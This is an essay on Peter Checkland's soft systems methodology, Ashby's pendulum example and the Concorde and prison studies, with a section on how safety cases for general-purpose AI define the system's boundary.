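# Systems as devices for inquiry: Peter Checkland's argument and what a safety case means by "the AI system"

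## What "system" can mean, and why a safety case has to name one

Systems thinking means studying things as organised wholes and looking at how their parts affect one another. Engineers use it to design aircraft and factories, and managers use it to understand organisations. People who practise it disagree about what a system is. Many engineers see a system as a thing in the world that someone can find, mark off from its surroundings and improve. Peter Checkland, a British management scientist, came to see a system as a model people use to question a situation.

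The disagreement matters in practice. In several industries a company must argue in writing that its system is safe, and developers of general-purpose AI have begun to write such arguments too. Each argument has to be about a particular system, and the meaning of "system" determines whether the writers discover that system, choose it, or do some of both.

### System, boundary and environment

Teaching material from the Open University defines a system in four parts. A system is an assembly of components connected in an organised way. Being in the system affects the components, and the system behaves differently if they leave. The system does something, and someone with an interest in it has identified it as a whole. A school is a system under this definition. It has teachers, pupils, rooms and a timetable, it runs differently when a good teacher leaves, it teaches children, and parents and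 inspectors identify it as a whole. The fourth part is unusual because it includes a person in the definition.

The Open University's *The language of systems* defines a system's environment as whatever lies outside the system but may still matter for understanding it. The boundary is where the system ends and the environment begins. It also uses the school to show that the boundary depends on what the observer thinks the system is for. Someone who sees the school as a way to teach a curriculum may leave the bus service outside the boundary, while a parent who relies on the school to look after a child during working hours will probably include it.

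The whole debate uses two terms from philosophy, ontology (the study of what exists) and epistemology (the study of how people come to know things). Whether the school is a system before anyone takes an interest in it is an ontological question, and what someone can learn by treating it as a system is an epistemological one. Reynolds and Holwell (2020), in *Introducing Systems Approaches*, use these terms to sort the field into two traditions, one that takes systems to represent real-world entities and one that takes them to be learning devices for inquiring into such entities.

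### Checkland's two stances

Checkland read chemistry at Oxford, then spent fourteen years as a manager at ICI, at that time Britain's largest manufacturing company, and ended in charge of a hundred researchers (Checkland, 2018, *Reflections on forty years in the management field*). According to the Operational Research Society's obituary, *Emeritus Professor Peter Checkland, Honorary Fellow* (2026), management science helped him there with recurring situations but much less with the complicated work of running the group. In 1969 he moved to Lancaster University, where a small department was trying out systems engineering on organisations, including the Concorde project. That work led to soft systems methodology (SSM), a procedure for improving a problematic situation by debating it with the help of several models. Checkland died on 17 May 2026, aged 95.

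In *Soft Systems Methodology*, a look back over thirty years of the work, Checkland (2000) distinguished two stances. In hard systems thinking, the world contains systems, some of which work badly, and an engineer can improve them by stating their objectives and designing to meet them. Checkland had once written in this vein, recommending in a 1972 statement (reproduced in Grand Valley State University's *Systems proposition*) that we take "the apparently chaotic universe to be a complex of interacting systems". Even then, Checkland was careful to call this a reasonable and useful way to take the universe, and added that where engineering proves impossible, the systems view still gives the best framework for debate.

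Soft systems thinkers see the world as complex and puzzling. They can organise their inquiry into it as a system without assuming that the world itself is arranged in systems. This moves what Checkland calls "systemicity", the property of being a system, from the world to the process of inquiry.

For Checkland, hard and soft systems thinking differ in what the speaker applies the word "system" to. Textbooks often say instead that hard thinking suits well-defined technical problems and soft thinking suits ill-defined human ones, which Checkland called "not untrue" but did not accept as the defining difference. An engineer can take the soft stance toward a chemical plant by using a diagram of it as one of several ways to raise questions, and a health minister can take the hard stance toward hospitals by assuming that "the health system" exists in the world and has objectives to be met. This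 matters for safety engineering because otherwise anyone could dismiss Checkland's argument on the ground that software is a technical matter.

Checkland also found that people who grasped the distinction one week had lost it by the next. He attributed this to everyday speech, in which people talk of the legal system or the transport system as if they were naming parts of the world, a habit that is hard to break.

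### Ashby's pendulums

Before Checkland, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already given the observer a part in picking out a system. Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he defined a system as "any arbitrarily selected set of variables". The experimenter selects these variables from the "machine", Ashby's word for the real object under study. Any real object has endlessly many variables. Someone studying how a pendulum swings records its angle and ignores the chemistry of the bob, the age of the alloy and the bacteria on its surface.

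Ashby wanted an objective test for which lists of variables are worth studying. The state of a system is the set of values that its variables have at one instant. Ashby called a system "absolute" if a given state always leads to the same later states, however the system arrived at it. In symbols, if *s*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, there is a fixed rule *F* such that *s*(*t* + *d*) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *d*) for every state and every interval *d*. A pendulum's angle alone fails this test, because a bob at ten degrees may be swinging up or down, so the same angle can lead to different later angles. The list passes if it also includes angular momentum, which captures how fast and in which direction the bob is moving.

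In Ashby's example, two pendulums swing independently behind a panel. The panel shows a clock and five readings: the angle of each pendulum, the angular momentum of each, and the brightness of the light on them. An experimenter who doesn't know what is behind the panel tries one list of variables after another. Of the 31 possible lists, only three are absolute: the angle and momentum of one pendulum, the angle and momentum of the other, and all four together. Nothing on the panel predicts the brightness, so no list that includes it is absolute.

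The result is partly chosen and partly discovered, because the experimenter can try any list but doesn't decide which ones pass. The test also doesn't give a single right answer, since the apparatus counts equally well as one system or as two.

Ashby's test has limits. He offered "absolute" as a working definition of a natural system, and only use could show whether the definition was sound. The test also depends on repeated trials with variables that someone can read off a dial. Nobody can restart a school from the same state a hundred times or read its purpose off a dial, so the test would have been little help in the situations Checkland worked on. It is more useful for machinery and a good deal of software.

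### The safety case and its three blanks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) connects their wider adoption with disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the Clapham rail crash. Before these disasters, operators mostly showed safety by complying with a regulator's detailed rules. Afterwards, regulators required operators to produce an adequate safety argument of their own.

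The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as an argument that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". Nobody can argue for that claim until someone has specified the system, the application and the environment. Kelly uses the example of a house brick, which is safe enough in a wall but dangerous when it is flying through the air, so nobody can argue that a brick as such is safe.

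Kelly lets the subject of a safety case be almost anything, from a network of pipes to a set of operating procedures, but the authors must say which version they mean. If the system belongs to a larger configuration, they must also say which boundaries and interfaces the argument covers. They should state what they exclude, such as sabotage, and how long they expect the system to last. These details matter because a test result is evidence about the thing tested. If the top claim names a later version or a larger assembly, the authors need a further argument that the result applies to it.

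A UK Ministry of Defence safety standard defines a system as a combination of elements "with defined boundaries" that people use together in a defined operating environment for some purpose. The elements may include personnel, procedures and data as well as equipment. The definition leaves open whether defining a boundary means recording one that already exists or drawing a new one.

Since 2024 the method has spread to AI. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute researches them. The three blanks are hard to fill in for a general-purpose model, because it has no single application and often acts through a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. "The AI system" might therefore mean the model alone, the model with its scaffold,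 or both plus the people who supervise them.

Feakins and colleagues complain that existing work on AI mostly argues about the moment of deployment, whereas in older industries a safety case follows the system from early design to decommissioning. They also object to a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. Part of this dispute is about whether the system's boundary in time includes the developer's choices during training.

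### Three claims about systems

Writers on systems tend to run together three claims that need separate arguments:

1. The boundary claim: where to draw a system's boundary is a choice.
2. The device claim: a model of a system is a tool for learning and not a description.
3. The no-systems claim: there are no systems in the world apart from people's inquiry into it.

Reynolds and Holwell move from one meaning of "system" to another within two sentences. They write that the wholes that interest a systems thinker are "not pre-determined or existing", and that people select them for a purpose. But selecting something does not show that it didn't already exist, since a shopper can select an apple that was already there. Reynolds and Holwell also report that systems practitioners now agree that systems are ultimately conceptual constructs. They cite no survey, and agreement among systems practitioners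 would not show that working engineers agree.

The boundary claim is the easiest of the three to accept. Meadows (2015) says in *Thinking in Systems* that the world is a continuum, and that where to draw a boundary depends on the questions people want to ask. Meadows also says that there are "no separate systems", which can sound like the no-systems claim, but one of the examples that follow shows that a chosen boundary can still be a bad one. In it, a town gets rid of its sewage by putting it in a river. Its planners may have drawn their boundary at the outfall pipe, but the towns downstream soon make it clear that the boundary has to include the whole river, because the water carries the waste to them wherever the planners draw the line.

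The device claim comes from Checkland, who wrote that the models in SSM are "not models of . . . anything". He contrasted them with an operational research model of a factory. Before anyone relies on a factory model, its builder might feed it six months of past inputs and check that the result is close to the factory's actual output. An SSM model does not have to pass such a check, because it is meant to provoke good questions. Checkland was writing only about the models in SSM and allowed that other models do represent things, so extending the device claim to all models of systems needs further support. The device claim also does not imply the no-systems claim. A head teacher can use a model of an ideal school to ask questions about a real one without taking any view on whether the real school is a system.

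Whether Checkland held the no-systems claim is harder to say. A philosophical critique, *Theory and practice of soft systems methodology*, attributes to him the view that the word "system" does not refer to real systems in the world, and argues that anyone who applies SSM's models in practice presupposes the realism this view denies. Checkland's own text is less definite. He warns readers not to think of problems and situations as existing "out there" in the way that we can assume a beech tree does, which does not call the tree's existence into question. He also complains that many things people call systems "do not in fact exhibit the characteristics" that the word properly implies, an odd complaint if nothing in the world could exhibit them. Checkland had certainly stopped applying the word to the world, but that decision about usage does not by itself establish anything about what the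 world contains.

Ashby's experimenter shows how someone can accept the boundary claim but reject the no-systems claim. The experimenter chooses the list of variables, but the pendulum's angle and momentum were already related in a way that fixed its next swing before anyone chose them. A defender of the no-systems claim can reply that pendulums and regularities in their motion exist, but that calling some of these "a system" adds only somebody's interest in them. The disagreement is then largely about whether a regularity that holds when nobody is looking should be called a system.

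For a safety case, it matters more whether anything can prove the chosen description wrong. Suppose a developer describes an AI model but leaves out its scaffold. Someone who accepts only the boundary claim can allow that choice and still object, after testing, that the product's behaviour depends on something the description omits, as the pendulum's swing depends on its momentum. Someone who accepts the no-systems claim can say the description is unhelpful, or wrong about the parts, but not that it is wrong about the system.

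## The Concorde study and the change in how Checkland used the word "system"

Checkland and his colleagues at Lancaster started from the hard stance. Thirty years later, he used one of their early studies, of the supersonic airliner Concorde, to explain why he had stopped thinking this way.

### What the Lancaster researchers assumed

Checkland recalled that Gwilym Jenkins, who founded the department, named it the Department of Systems Engineering and rejected "Systems Analysis" because he thought people should go beyond analysing things and build something. With Philip Youle, a manager at ICI, Jenkins started a programme of action research, in which researchers take part in an organisation's attempt to change something and use the experience as their evidence. According to *Introduction to SSM 2023* (2026), they wanted to know whether systems engineering would work on "a broad spectrum of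 management problems".

The Lancaster researchers took their method from the Bell Telephone Company, whose engineers had developed it from their own projects. As Checkland later described it with the consultant John Poulter, the engineer names a system, defines its objectives and then uses a set of techniques to make the system meet them. Naming the system is easy enough for a telephone exchange but takes some theory for a company. For this, the researchers used the writer S. L. Optner's 1965 idea that an organisation is a system whose sub-systems are functions such as production, marketing and finance. Jenkins expected each project to add to a stock of knowledge about production, distribution and purchasing systems, which people would use to design better ones.

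Looking back, Checkland found that this plan assumed that the world contains such systems and that stating a system's objectives is enough to characterise it. A production system's objective, for example, might be to make a product of a certain quality at a certain rate, with a certain use of resources and within legal and environmental limits. Once this objective is agreed, an engineer can compare the factory's actual rate with the stated one and look for the cause of any shortfall. The objective also helps the engineer set the boundary of the study, which would include a machine that slows the line but probably not the colour of the canteen walls.

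Checkland reports that the situations the researchers met were always too complex for a straightforward use of systems engineering. The people involved could not easily say what the system was or what its objectives were, and this was usually part of why they thought they had a problem.

The first study in the programme was of a failing textile company. A new marketing director, the first senior manager the company had hired from outside, brought the researchers in. The other managers were a close group, and their distrust of the new director limited what the director could do. A researcher could have written sensible marketing objectives for the company without noticing this distrust.

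### Four descriptions of Concorde

David Farrah, a director of the British Aircraft Corporation, asked the Lancaster department to use systems engineering to see how the Concorde project might be improved. Checkland and his colleague Dave Thomas began by asking what the system was and what its objectives were, and gave what seemed the obvious answer, "a system to carry out the project". It did not occur to them that Concorde could be anything other than an engineering project.

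In his retrospect, Checkland wrote that he and Thomas had, without noticing, chosen both which purposeful activity to model and which worldview to model it from. They could have picked a different activity, such as managing relations with the British Government, which was paying for the work, or sustaining a European precision engineering industry, which Concorde would help to stimulate. Or they could have kept the activity of carrying out the project but changed the worldview, treating the project as political.

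Checkland named these alternatives without working them out, but we can infer where each would have led. Someone who saw the project as engineering, and modelled it as "a system to carry out the project", would study design work, testing, assembly schedules and costs. They would look for bottlenecks and count anything that delivered a sound aircraft sooner or more cheaply as an improvement.

A team that modelled relations with the Government would have looked at how the company estimated its costs, who passed the estimates to ministers, and which officials could stop the money. It might have recommended more cautious forecasts, even though these do nothing to speed up the aircraft. A team interested in the European engineering industry would have spent its time with suppliers, asking what skills they were gaining and what work they would have once Concorde was finished. On this view, an expensive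 component could count as a success if a small firm learned something from making it that it could sell elsewhere.

Britain and France signed the Concorde agreement in November 1962, while Britain was trying to join the European Common Market. That day, the British Government let it be known that it expected to be a member within a year. A few weeks later, President de Gaulle of France told a press conference that the negotiations might well fail, and he made the aircraft a test of Britain's sincerity. A team that read Concorde as a political project, with this history in mind, would have asked what each government needed from the partnership. If the engineers had proposed moving all the assembly work to one country to save money, the change would have improved the engineering project but might have removed one government's reason for taking part.

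All four descriptions could be true at once. The Government paid, suppliers got work, and the two countries had political reasons for building an aircraft together. The facts about Concorde did not determine which description was the system, so the team had to choose. This supports the boundary claim. It gives much less support to the no-systems claim, because whichever description the team chose, it would still have had plenty to find out. It could have learned, for instance, that ministers gave little attention to the company's cost estimates. The political description could also go out of date. De Gaulle left office in April 1969, the year the Lancaster studies began, so anyone who adopted that description would have had to check how much of the politics of 1962 still applied.

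### How much the Concorde story can prove

Checkland told this story himself, in support of a method he had spent three decades developing. He ended it with the choice of model and did not say what the model contained, what the team recommended or whether the company took the advice.

A retelling on the website of the Vanguard Method, an approach to managing organisations, draws on Magnus Ramage and Karen Shipp's book *Systems Thinkers*. It repeats some of Checkland's phrases almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence, though it adds that the project was late and over budget. It also changes his point. Checkland wrote only that a political model "might be as useful as" the technical one, or perhaps more useful. In the retelling, a larger set of political objectives was "at work" behind the stated ones, and Checkland had failed to see it. This replaces one set of real objectives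 with another, so it is still the hard stance. An account by Farrah or Thomas, or the company's own papers, would be a better check.

A systems engineer might also blame the team rather than the method, since someone naming a system and its objectives is free to ask the people paying for the project what they want from it. Checkland had explained in his first paper on the methodology, in 1972, why this kind of dispute is hard to settle. A critic can respond to a reported success by asking how anyone knows that an improvised approach would not have worked better, and a defender can respond to a reported failure by asking whether the team used the methodology badly. Checkland was protecting his new methodology from hasty verdicts, but the same argument applies to the systems engineering he was giving up.

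The number of studies matters more than the Concorde study itself. In a chapter for *Rethinking the Process of Operational Research and Systems Analysis* (1984), edited by Rolfe Tomlinson and Istvan Kiss, Checkland put the total at about 150, most of them modest in size. Researchers at Lancaster and colleagues at the Open University had carried them out, along with a consultancy that Lancaster owned. If people repeatedly failed to agree on what the system was, one team's inexperience does not explain it well. But these studies were not a fair sample of management problems. Managers who already agree on an objective have less reason to call in a university, so the researchers probably saw a disproportionate number of cases in which nobody agreed.

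### When "what are its objectives?" has an answer

Checkland's clearest example of a missing answer is the Common Agricultural Policy, the European Community's programme for supporting farming. In Checkland's summary, the Treaty of Rome gives the policy three equally important objectives: to increase farm productivity, safeguard farm jobs, and give consumers the best possible service. He says progress towards any one will set back the other two.

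This is a little too strong, since higher productivity can help consumers by making food cheaper. But productivity does conflict with jobs. If farms produce an amount of food *Q* and each worker produces *p*, the number of workers is *Q*/*p*. When total output stays the same and output per worker rises by 10 per cent, farms need about 9 per cent fewer workers.

Engineers have a standard way of handling conflicting objectives, which is to give each one a weight and look for the design with the highest weighted total. But somebody has to choose the weights, and calling two objectives equally important doesn't settle how many jobs a 10 per cent rise in productivity is worth. A farm worker and a shopper could agree on every fact about European farming and still answer that differently. Checkland considered the reply that the policy has one overall objective, to keep the balance between the three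 objectives politically acceptable. He found this "not a very useful definition" for engineering. An engineer would have trouble designing to it, because what is acceptable can change at the next election.

He contrasted the policy with a plant that makes phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make plastics. "Increase the productivity of this plant as much as possible" is a problem an engineer can define technically. Once the managers decide how to measure productivity, the engineer can change a temperature or a catalyst and measure whether output has gone up.

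The moon landing, like Concorde, was a political project. In 1961 President Kennedy set the objective of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Anyone could tell whether NASA had met this objective, and in the 1984 chapter Checkland credited its systems engineers with meeting it. He also wrote that someone could model NASA as an engineering activity, as a political one or as part of "showbiz", since it put its most spectacular exploits on television. Although NASA could be described in these different ways, the hard approach succeeded because the engineers could take Kennedy's objective as given.

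Concorde's political side does not show that Checkland and Thomas were wrong to treat the project as engineering. They would have been wrong if the people involved disagreed about what the project was for, or if its troubles came from something an engineering model left out. Checkland's account makes both plausible but doesn't establish either.

### The change from 1971 to 1990

The Concorde study did not immediately change how Checkland used the word "system". The first studies took place in 1969, and in the 1972 paper he still wrote phrases such as "In soft systems like those of the three studies under discussion". A soft system in this sense is a thing in the world that is less determinate than a hard one. Checkland later described the phrase as a leftover from hard thinking and said that he would not have written it a few years afterwards. The procedure in the same paper had already moved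 away from hard thinking, because it ended with people changing their situation, whereas a systems engineer would have ended by introducing or improving a system.

Checkland's 1984 chapter grew out of talks he gave in August and September 1980, and it mixes the old and new ways of speaking. He wrote that the models in his methodology are "not models of part of the real world", and that hard thinkers suppose the world contains systems. Both remarks fit his later view. But he also divided practical work into work with "hard" (concrete) systems and work with "soft" (conceptual) ones, and he matched each approach to a kind of situation. The hard approach suited natural regularities and tasks with a clear logic, such as assembling a product, while the soft approach suited situations in which the meanings people give to events matter most.

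This is very close to the textbook version of the distinction, which Checkland later declined to accept as the definition. Textbook writers could have got it from him. But the chapter also qualifies the distinction. Checkland advised that even when a situation clearly seems technical, the analyst should begin by examining the context in which people see it as technical, because seeing it that way is a decision that shuts out other meanings. He therefore called the hard approach a special case of the soft one.

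His first book, *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice*, came out in 1981 and is also transitional. In it he sorted systems into five classes, which SEBoK's *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice* (2024), an entry in an online guide for systems engineers, lists as natural, designed physical, designed abstract, human activity and transcendental. By including natural and designed physical systems, he was still using the word for things in the world. But the book also presented SSM as a cycle of seven stages that separated the everyday world from the systems thinking about it, and the models belonged to the thinking.

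Later that year, in *Handbook of Systems Analysis*, Checkland (1981) used "hard" and "soft" for the two ends of a range of problems and warned that most studies contain some of each. He also used the word "system" for two separate things, the problem with everything connected to it and the work of solving it. By his later definition, a soft thinker would call only the second a system.

The working paper includes a story that resembles the Concorde one. Checkland and a colleague visited a group of advisers to a Western European government. The advisers complained that they carefully analysed several courses of action, but ministers then decided for political reasons. Checkland replied, in effect, that ministers are politicians and that the advisers should have included political objectives in their analysis. This is sensible advice, but a hard thinker could accept all of it, because it adds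 to the list of objectives without changing the idea that objectives define the problem.

Checkland later singled out the statement that hard and soft thinkers differ in where they apply the word "system" as the decisive one, and dated it to *O.R. and the Systems Movement* (Checkland, 1983), published two years after the book. In that paper he compared systems engineering and systems analysis with operational research, the use of mathematical methods to improve operations. He objected that all three rely on logic in situations where logic may not be what matters most, and he proposed replacing the aim of optimising with the aim of learning. That contrast also runs through the 1984 chapter, which originated in the 1980 talks, so it was probably not new in 1983.

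Sue Holwell, who wrote a book with Checkland, traced the change through his publications in her 1997 thesis. She found eight ways of explaining the difference between hard and soft in the work from 1971 to 1990. The earliest assumed that both hard and soft systems exist in the world. Holwell was a close colleague and not a neutral judge, but other people can check the published texts she compared. Her count fits Checkland's own account that he and his colleagues felt their way towards the definition.

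Checkland explained the Concorde study in terms of "relevant systems" and world-views, a vocabulary he had largely worked out after the study. His account is therefore better evidence of what he came to think about the study than of what changed his mind at the time.

The order of events also raises doubt about one of his later explanations. Writing with Poulter, Checkland said that bringing worldviews into the method had meant giving up the picture of the world as made up of systems. But in the 1984 chapter he had brought in worldviews without fully giving up that picture. He allowed several valid accounts of NASA, each from its own worldview, yet in the same passage he wrote of systems, "natural or man-made", that everyone could describe in the same way. Making room for worldviews gave him a reason to stop treating human organisations as systems with one correct description, but he needed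 a separate argument to stop calling anything in the world a system.

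## The prison example: how a model of a system is used to ask questions

The shortest example of using an SSM model to ask questions comes from a chapter by Checkland and Poulter. One person sees a prison as a place of punishment and another as a place of rehabilitation. An analyst can build one model as if the prison were only "a punishment system" and another as if it were only "a rehabilitation system", then use both to learn about the real prison.

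### Two models of one prison

Both are purposeful activity models, sets of linked activities that would together achieve a stated purpose. The analyst writes a sentence defining what the system does, how and why, and then works out which activities that sentence requires. Some activities depend on others. For example, painting a fence depends on first getting the paint. Each model also needs an activity for checking how well the others are going, so that someone can make changes. Checkland and Poulter suggest using five to nine main activities, because people can think about that many at once. Checkland thought any model should take about twenty minutes to build.

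The two short prison models follow Checkland and Poulter's rules, but Checkland and Poulter did not draw them. The punishment model below is based on the assumptions that people who break the law deserve a penalty, that a court decides how large it should be, and that a prison exists to deliver it.

| Punishment system: activity | Depends on | Questions about the real prison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the prisoner and the court's sentence | | Who checks that the papers match the person? |
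| 2. Work out the release date | 1 | Who calculates it, and does anyone check the result? |
| 3. Decide which freedoms the sentence takes away | 1 | Is there a written list, or does each wing decide for itself? |
| 4. Hold the prisoner and withhold those freedoms | 3 | Do prisoners lose anything else, such as family visits? |
| 5. Compare the penalty with the sentence | 1, 4 | Does anybody do this? What would count as too much or too little? |
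| 6. Release the prisoner on the due date | 2, 4 | How many people leave late, and who answers for it? |

The rehabilitation model takes for granted that people offend for reasons that can change, and that a prison exists to help change them.

| Rehabilitation system: activity | Depends on | Questions about the real prison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out what led the person to offend | | Who asks, how soon after arrival, and who reads the answer? |
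| 2. Agree a plan with the prisoner | 1 | Does every prisoner have one? |
| 3. Provide the teaching, treatment or work in the plan | 2 | How long is the waiting list? Do people finish what they start? |
| 4. Arrange housing, work and support outside | 2 | Whose job is this, and when do they begin? |
| 5. Release the prisoner when ready | 3, 4 | Who judges this? What happens to someone who is ready early? |
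| 6. Find out how the person gets on, and improve the work | 5 | Does the prison ever learn who offends again? |

Checkland and Poulter describe a chart like this, with activities down one side and questions along the other, as probably the most common formal way to use a model. Their standard questions for any activity are whether it happens, who does it, how and when, and whether someone else could do it or do it differently. They advise moving quickly past rows that interest nobody. They also found that groups find it very hard to say how they would judge whether an activity is going well. Prison staff, for example, would probably find it much easier to name the person who runs the carpentry course than to say what would show that it works.

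The two models draw attention to different aspects of the same facts. Suppose the prison is short of staff and keeps prisoners in their cells for most of the day. Someone using the punishment model would notice that the prisoners are suffering a penalty no court ordered, while someone using the rehabilitation model would notice that they are missing their classes.

Some problems show up under only one of the models. The rehabilitation model has no fixed release date, so nobody using it would find out that people are leaving late. It even gives a reason to keep someone who has served the full sentence but doesn't seem ready, which is plainly unjust under the punishment model. Nobody using the punishment model would worry about moving a prisoner halfway through a reading course, because the sentence continues the same way in either prison. The punishment model also ends at release, so it gives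 no reason to ask where people will sleep on their first night out.

### Relevant instead of accurate

Checkland and Poulter say that such models "never describe the real world" because each rests on a single pure worldview, while a real situation always contains several. They make the same point about the Olympic Games, which look different to the host city, the athletes, the sponsors, the hot dog sellers and a terrorist group seeking publicity, so no single model could be relevant to all of them.

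This reason doesn't quite support the word "never". A model can show one aspect of a prison and still be a partial description of it, just as a plan of a building's pipes describes the building without showing the wiring. The punishment model fails as a description for two other reasons. It represents the prison as *only* a punishment system, which is false, and it includes activities that may not happen there. If nobody in the prison compares the penalty with the sentence, an analyst who wanted an accurate description would have to delete that row, but the gap it shows may be the most useful thing in the table.

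People often slip back into describing the existing system. Checkland and Poulter worked with a distribution manager who kept drawing how the department already operated, which left nothing to compare it with except itself. Others make the opposite mistake of treating the model as an ideal. Drexel University's *The Process of Soft Systems Methodology* tells students that, at best, their model represents "a more effective way of achieving the desired work goals". Checkland and Poulter reject this reading. A third model of the prison, as a system for training criminals, shows why. It would put beginners in cells with experienced offenders, give them plenty of time to talk and help them keep in touch after release. Nobody would want to run such a prison, but a governor could learn a lot by asking which of these activities already happen, and would be glad if some did not.

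Accuracy still matters when people answer the questions. For example, staff may give the wrong number when asked "How many people left late last year?" The analyst chooses the model but has to discover how the prison compares with it. The tables can be useful without being accurate, which supports the claim that models of this sort are devices for inquiry.

Checkland asks for models that are relevant to a debate about the situation and how to improve it, rather than accurate ones. In their early studies, he and his colleagues modelled only systems that matched a company's departments. Later, at a petrochemical company, they modelled a system to innovate in that industry, a job that no department had. They found some of the model's activities going on in research, some in production and some in marketing, and others not at all. People in the company found the model helpful for debate because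 its boundary cut across the departments.

An analyst can check a model against its definition. Every phrase in the definition should lead to something in the model, and every activity in the model should trace back to the definition. Checkland and Poulter call a model that passes this check "defensible" rather than "correct", because two competent people may read the same definition differently and build different models. Relevance is harder to check. They advise dropping a model that doesn't lead to energetic discussion and trying a more radical one. But lively discussion is an unreliable sign of relevance, because prison staff might argue for hours over a model of the kitchens without discussing late releases.

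*Validity in soft systems methodology* (2003) agrees that checking these models against reality is useless, but proposes a broader meaning of validity and describes parts of the subject as neglected. Some wider test seems necessary if people will act on what they learn. Anyone relying on a model's predictions also needs the model to be true enough for that purpose, and a relevant model may not be.

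### Accommodation

This kind of inquiry has no natural end, because the answers lead to new models, which raise more questions. Checkland ended it when the people involved reached an accommodation, meaning a change they could all live with despite their different worldviews. The change must be desirable given the models, and feasible for these particular people with their history and culture.

In the prison, an officer who believes in punishment and a teacher who believes in rehabilitation may never agree on what the place is for. Both might still accept two new rules: a second person checks every release date, and no prisoner changes prisons mid-course unless security requires it. The officer can accept these rules because they don't make any sentence shorter or easier, and the teacher can because more pupils finish their courses. If the officials who arrange transfers refuse to cooperate,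 the second rule is still desirable but no longer feasible, and the discussion has to continue.

Checkland and Poulter complain that most commentators confuse accommodation with consensus, and they regard consensus as rare except on trivial matters. Their example is the British coal strikes of the 1970s. Miners were on strike against the Coal Board, but members of their union went down every mine every day to keep the water pumps running, because a mine without pumps floods and is lost. The two sides disagreed about pay but kept to an accommodation that protected the industry.

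The accommodation can also take a form that nobody envisaged at the start. At a magazine company, the publishers and printers often argued about where to print each title. The printers saw themselves as printers for hire and treated the company's own magazines no differently from a competitor's. A full merger of the two sides was out of the question. After discussions using the models, which were on flip charts around the walls, the company set up a small central unit with part-time staff from both sides.

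An accommodation shows that people are willing to act together, not that the change will work or that anyone's view of the situation is right. *Business Processes* overlooks this when it attributes to Checkland the idea that a description of a system counts as valid once everyone involved agrees on it. The officer and the teacher have agreed on two rules, but neither has accepted the other's description of the prison.

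What people can "live with" also depends on how much power they have. Checkland and Poulter tell of two managers at a consultancy who began to disagree during an interview. One pointed out that the other had never known Tom, the firm's dead founder. The researchers concluded that a change there was likely to be feasible only if the people who had known Tom supported it. This was sensible practical advice, but it meant that the existing hierarchy determined which changes were possible. Prisoners have less power than a junior consultant, and they may "live with" a change only because they cannot refuse it.

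SSM does let the analyst include prisoners, even if the governor is paying for the study, by listing everyone with a stake in the situation. Checkland and Poulter criticise a manager at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for saying that its analysts serve a decision-maker who legitimately holds power. But being listed doesn't make it safe for a prisoner to speak freely in front of an officer. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) reports critical theorists' view that power distorts soft debate as well as technical analysis, but adds that they have mostly offered criticism rather than a practical alternative.

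### Why "holon" did not replace "system"

Checkland's choice of words made his idea harder to grasp. Someone who hears "a punishment system" is likely to think of the prison itself, partly because people commonly talk about "the prison system". Even "human activity system", Checkland's own name for his models, sounded like a name for a group of people at work.

In 1988 Checkland proposed calling the abstract idea of a whole a "holon", a word invented by the writer Arthur Koestler. The prison would then simply be called a prison, and the punishment model would be a holon that someone uses to ask questions about it. Holwell took up the word in her 1997 rules for what counts as using SSM. But Checkland's later chapter with Poulter goes back to "system", and he conceded that "human activity system" was probably too well established to remove. Readers who learn "holon" from a specialist book might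 still hear "system" used in the old way on the news.

The new word, "holon", also acquired the two meanings that Checkland had wanted to separate. Koestler had used it for anything that is both a whole and a part of something larger, including living things, so it never referred only to ideas. Blockley, in *WHY do we need holons?*, applies it to a beam, which is a whole with its own strength and also part of a structure. Gitau, Gitau and Waltner-Toews, writing about farming in tropical highlands, say that a holon corresponds to something in the real world in hard methods but may not in soft methods.

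### Can anyone show that the method works?

Checkland's 1972 argument about disputed successes and failures led him to call any methodology for human situations "undecidable". He later said this was because the result depends on the user, the methodology and the situation as the user sees it, so an outsider can sensibly judge only the combination of all three.

In symbols, let *R*(*u*, *m*, *s*) be the result when user *u* applies methodology *m* in situation *s*. The contribution of SSM, compared with some other approach *n*, is

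*R*(*u*, SSM, *s*) − *R*(*u*, *n*, *s*).

After a prison has used soft systems methodology (SSM), people can observe the result, but nobody can observe what would have happened with a different approach, because nobody can go back to the same day and try one.

The same difficulty arises for every patient in a drug trial, since nobody can both take a drug and not take it. Researchers therefore give the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, then compare the average results. Checkland and Poulter describe this procedure, but they think human situations are too varied and changeable for such experiments. But patients vary too, and random assignment is useful because it doesn't require them to be alike. Researchers could randomly choose twenty of forty prisons to use SSM and give the other twenty the same number of ordinary meetings with a facilitator.

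Such a trial would be hard to run. Users are supposed to adapt SSM to each situation, so the twenty prisons would not all be doing the same thing. The trial would have to test the policy of teaching people SSM and letting them adapt it. People with different worldviews would also disagree about what counts as a good result, though researchers could record late releases, completed courses and later offences separately. Forty prisons might be too few to detect a small effect. These practical problems are serious, but the question is still decidable in principle, even though Checkland's argument shows that a single case cannot settle it.

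Salner objects in *Beyond Checkland & Scholes*, drawing on long experience of supervising doctoral students. She argues that observers can tell competent from incompetent use of SSM, helped by SSM's own criteria for monitoring an activity, and can compare what someone did with what the methodology prescribes. She also says students routinely compare SSM with other methods when choosing one for a dissertation, by asking what skills and time each will need. Her points about observers weaken the excuse that any failure might be the user's fault. But a student can choose the more manageable method without knowing which leads to better results for an organisation, so the students' comparisons don't establish that.

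Salner also says that SSM users check their results mainly by asking the participants whether anything changed and whether it mattered to them. She considers this a respectable technique but not sufficient alone. Some of her students confused the organisation's satisfaction with a research finding. One was furious when the university would not accept a dissertation, because the company had been so pleased with the project that it had offered the student a job. Others thought they had nothing to write about because the participants were unhappy and nothing had improved.

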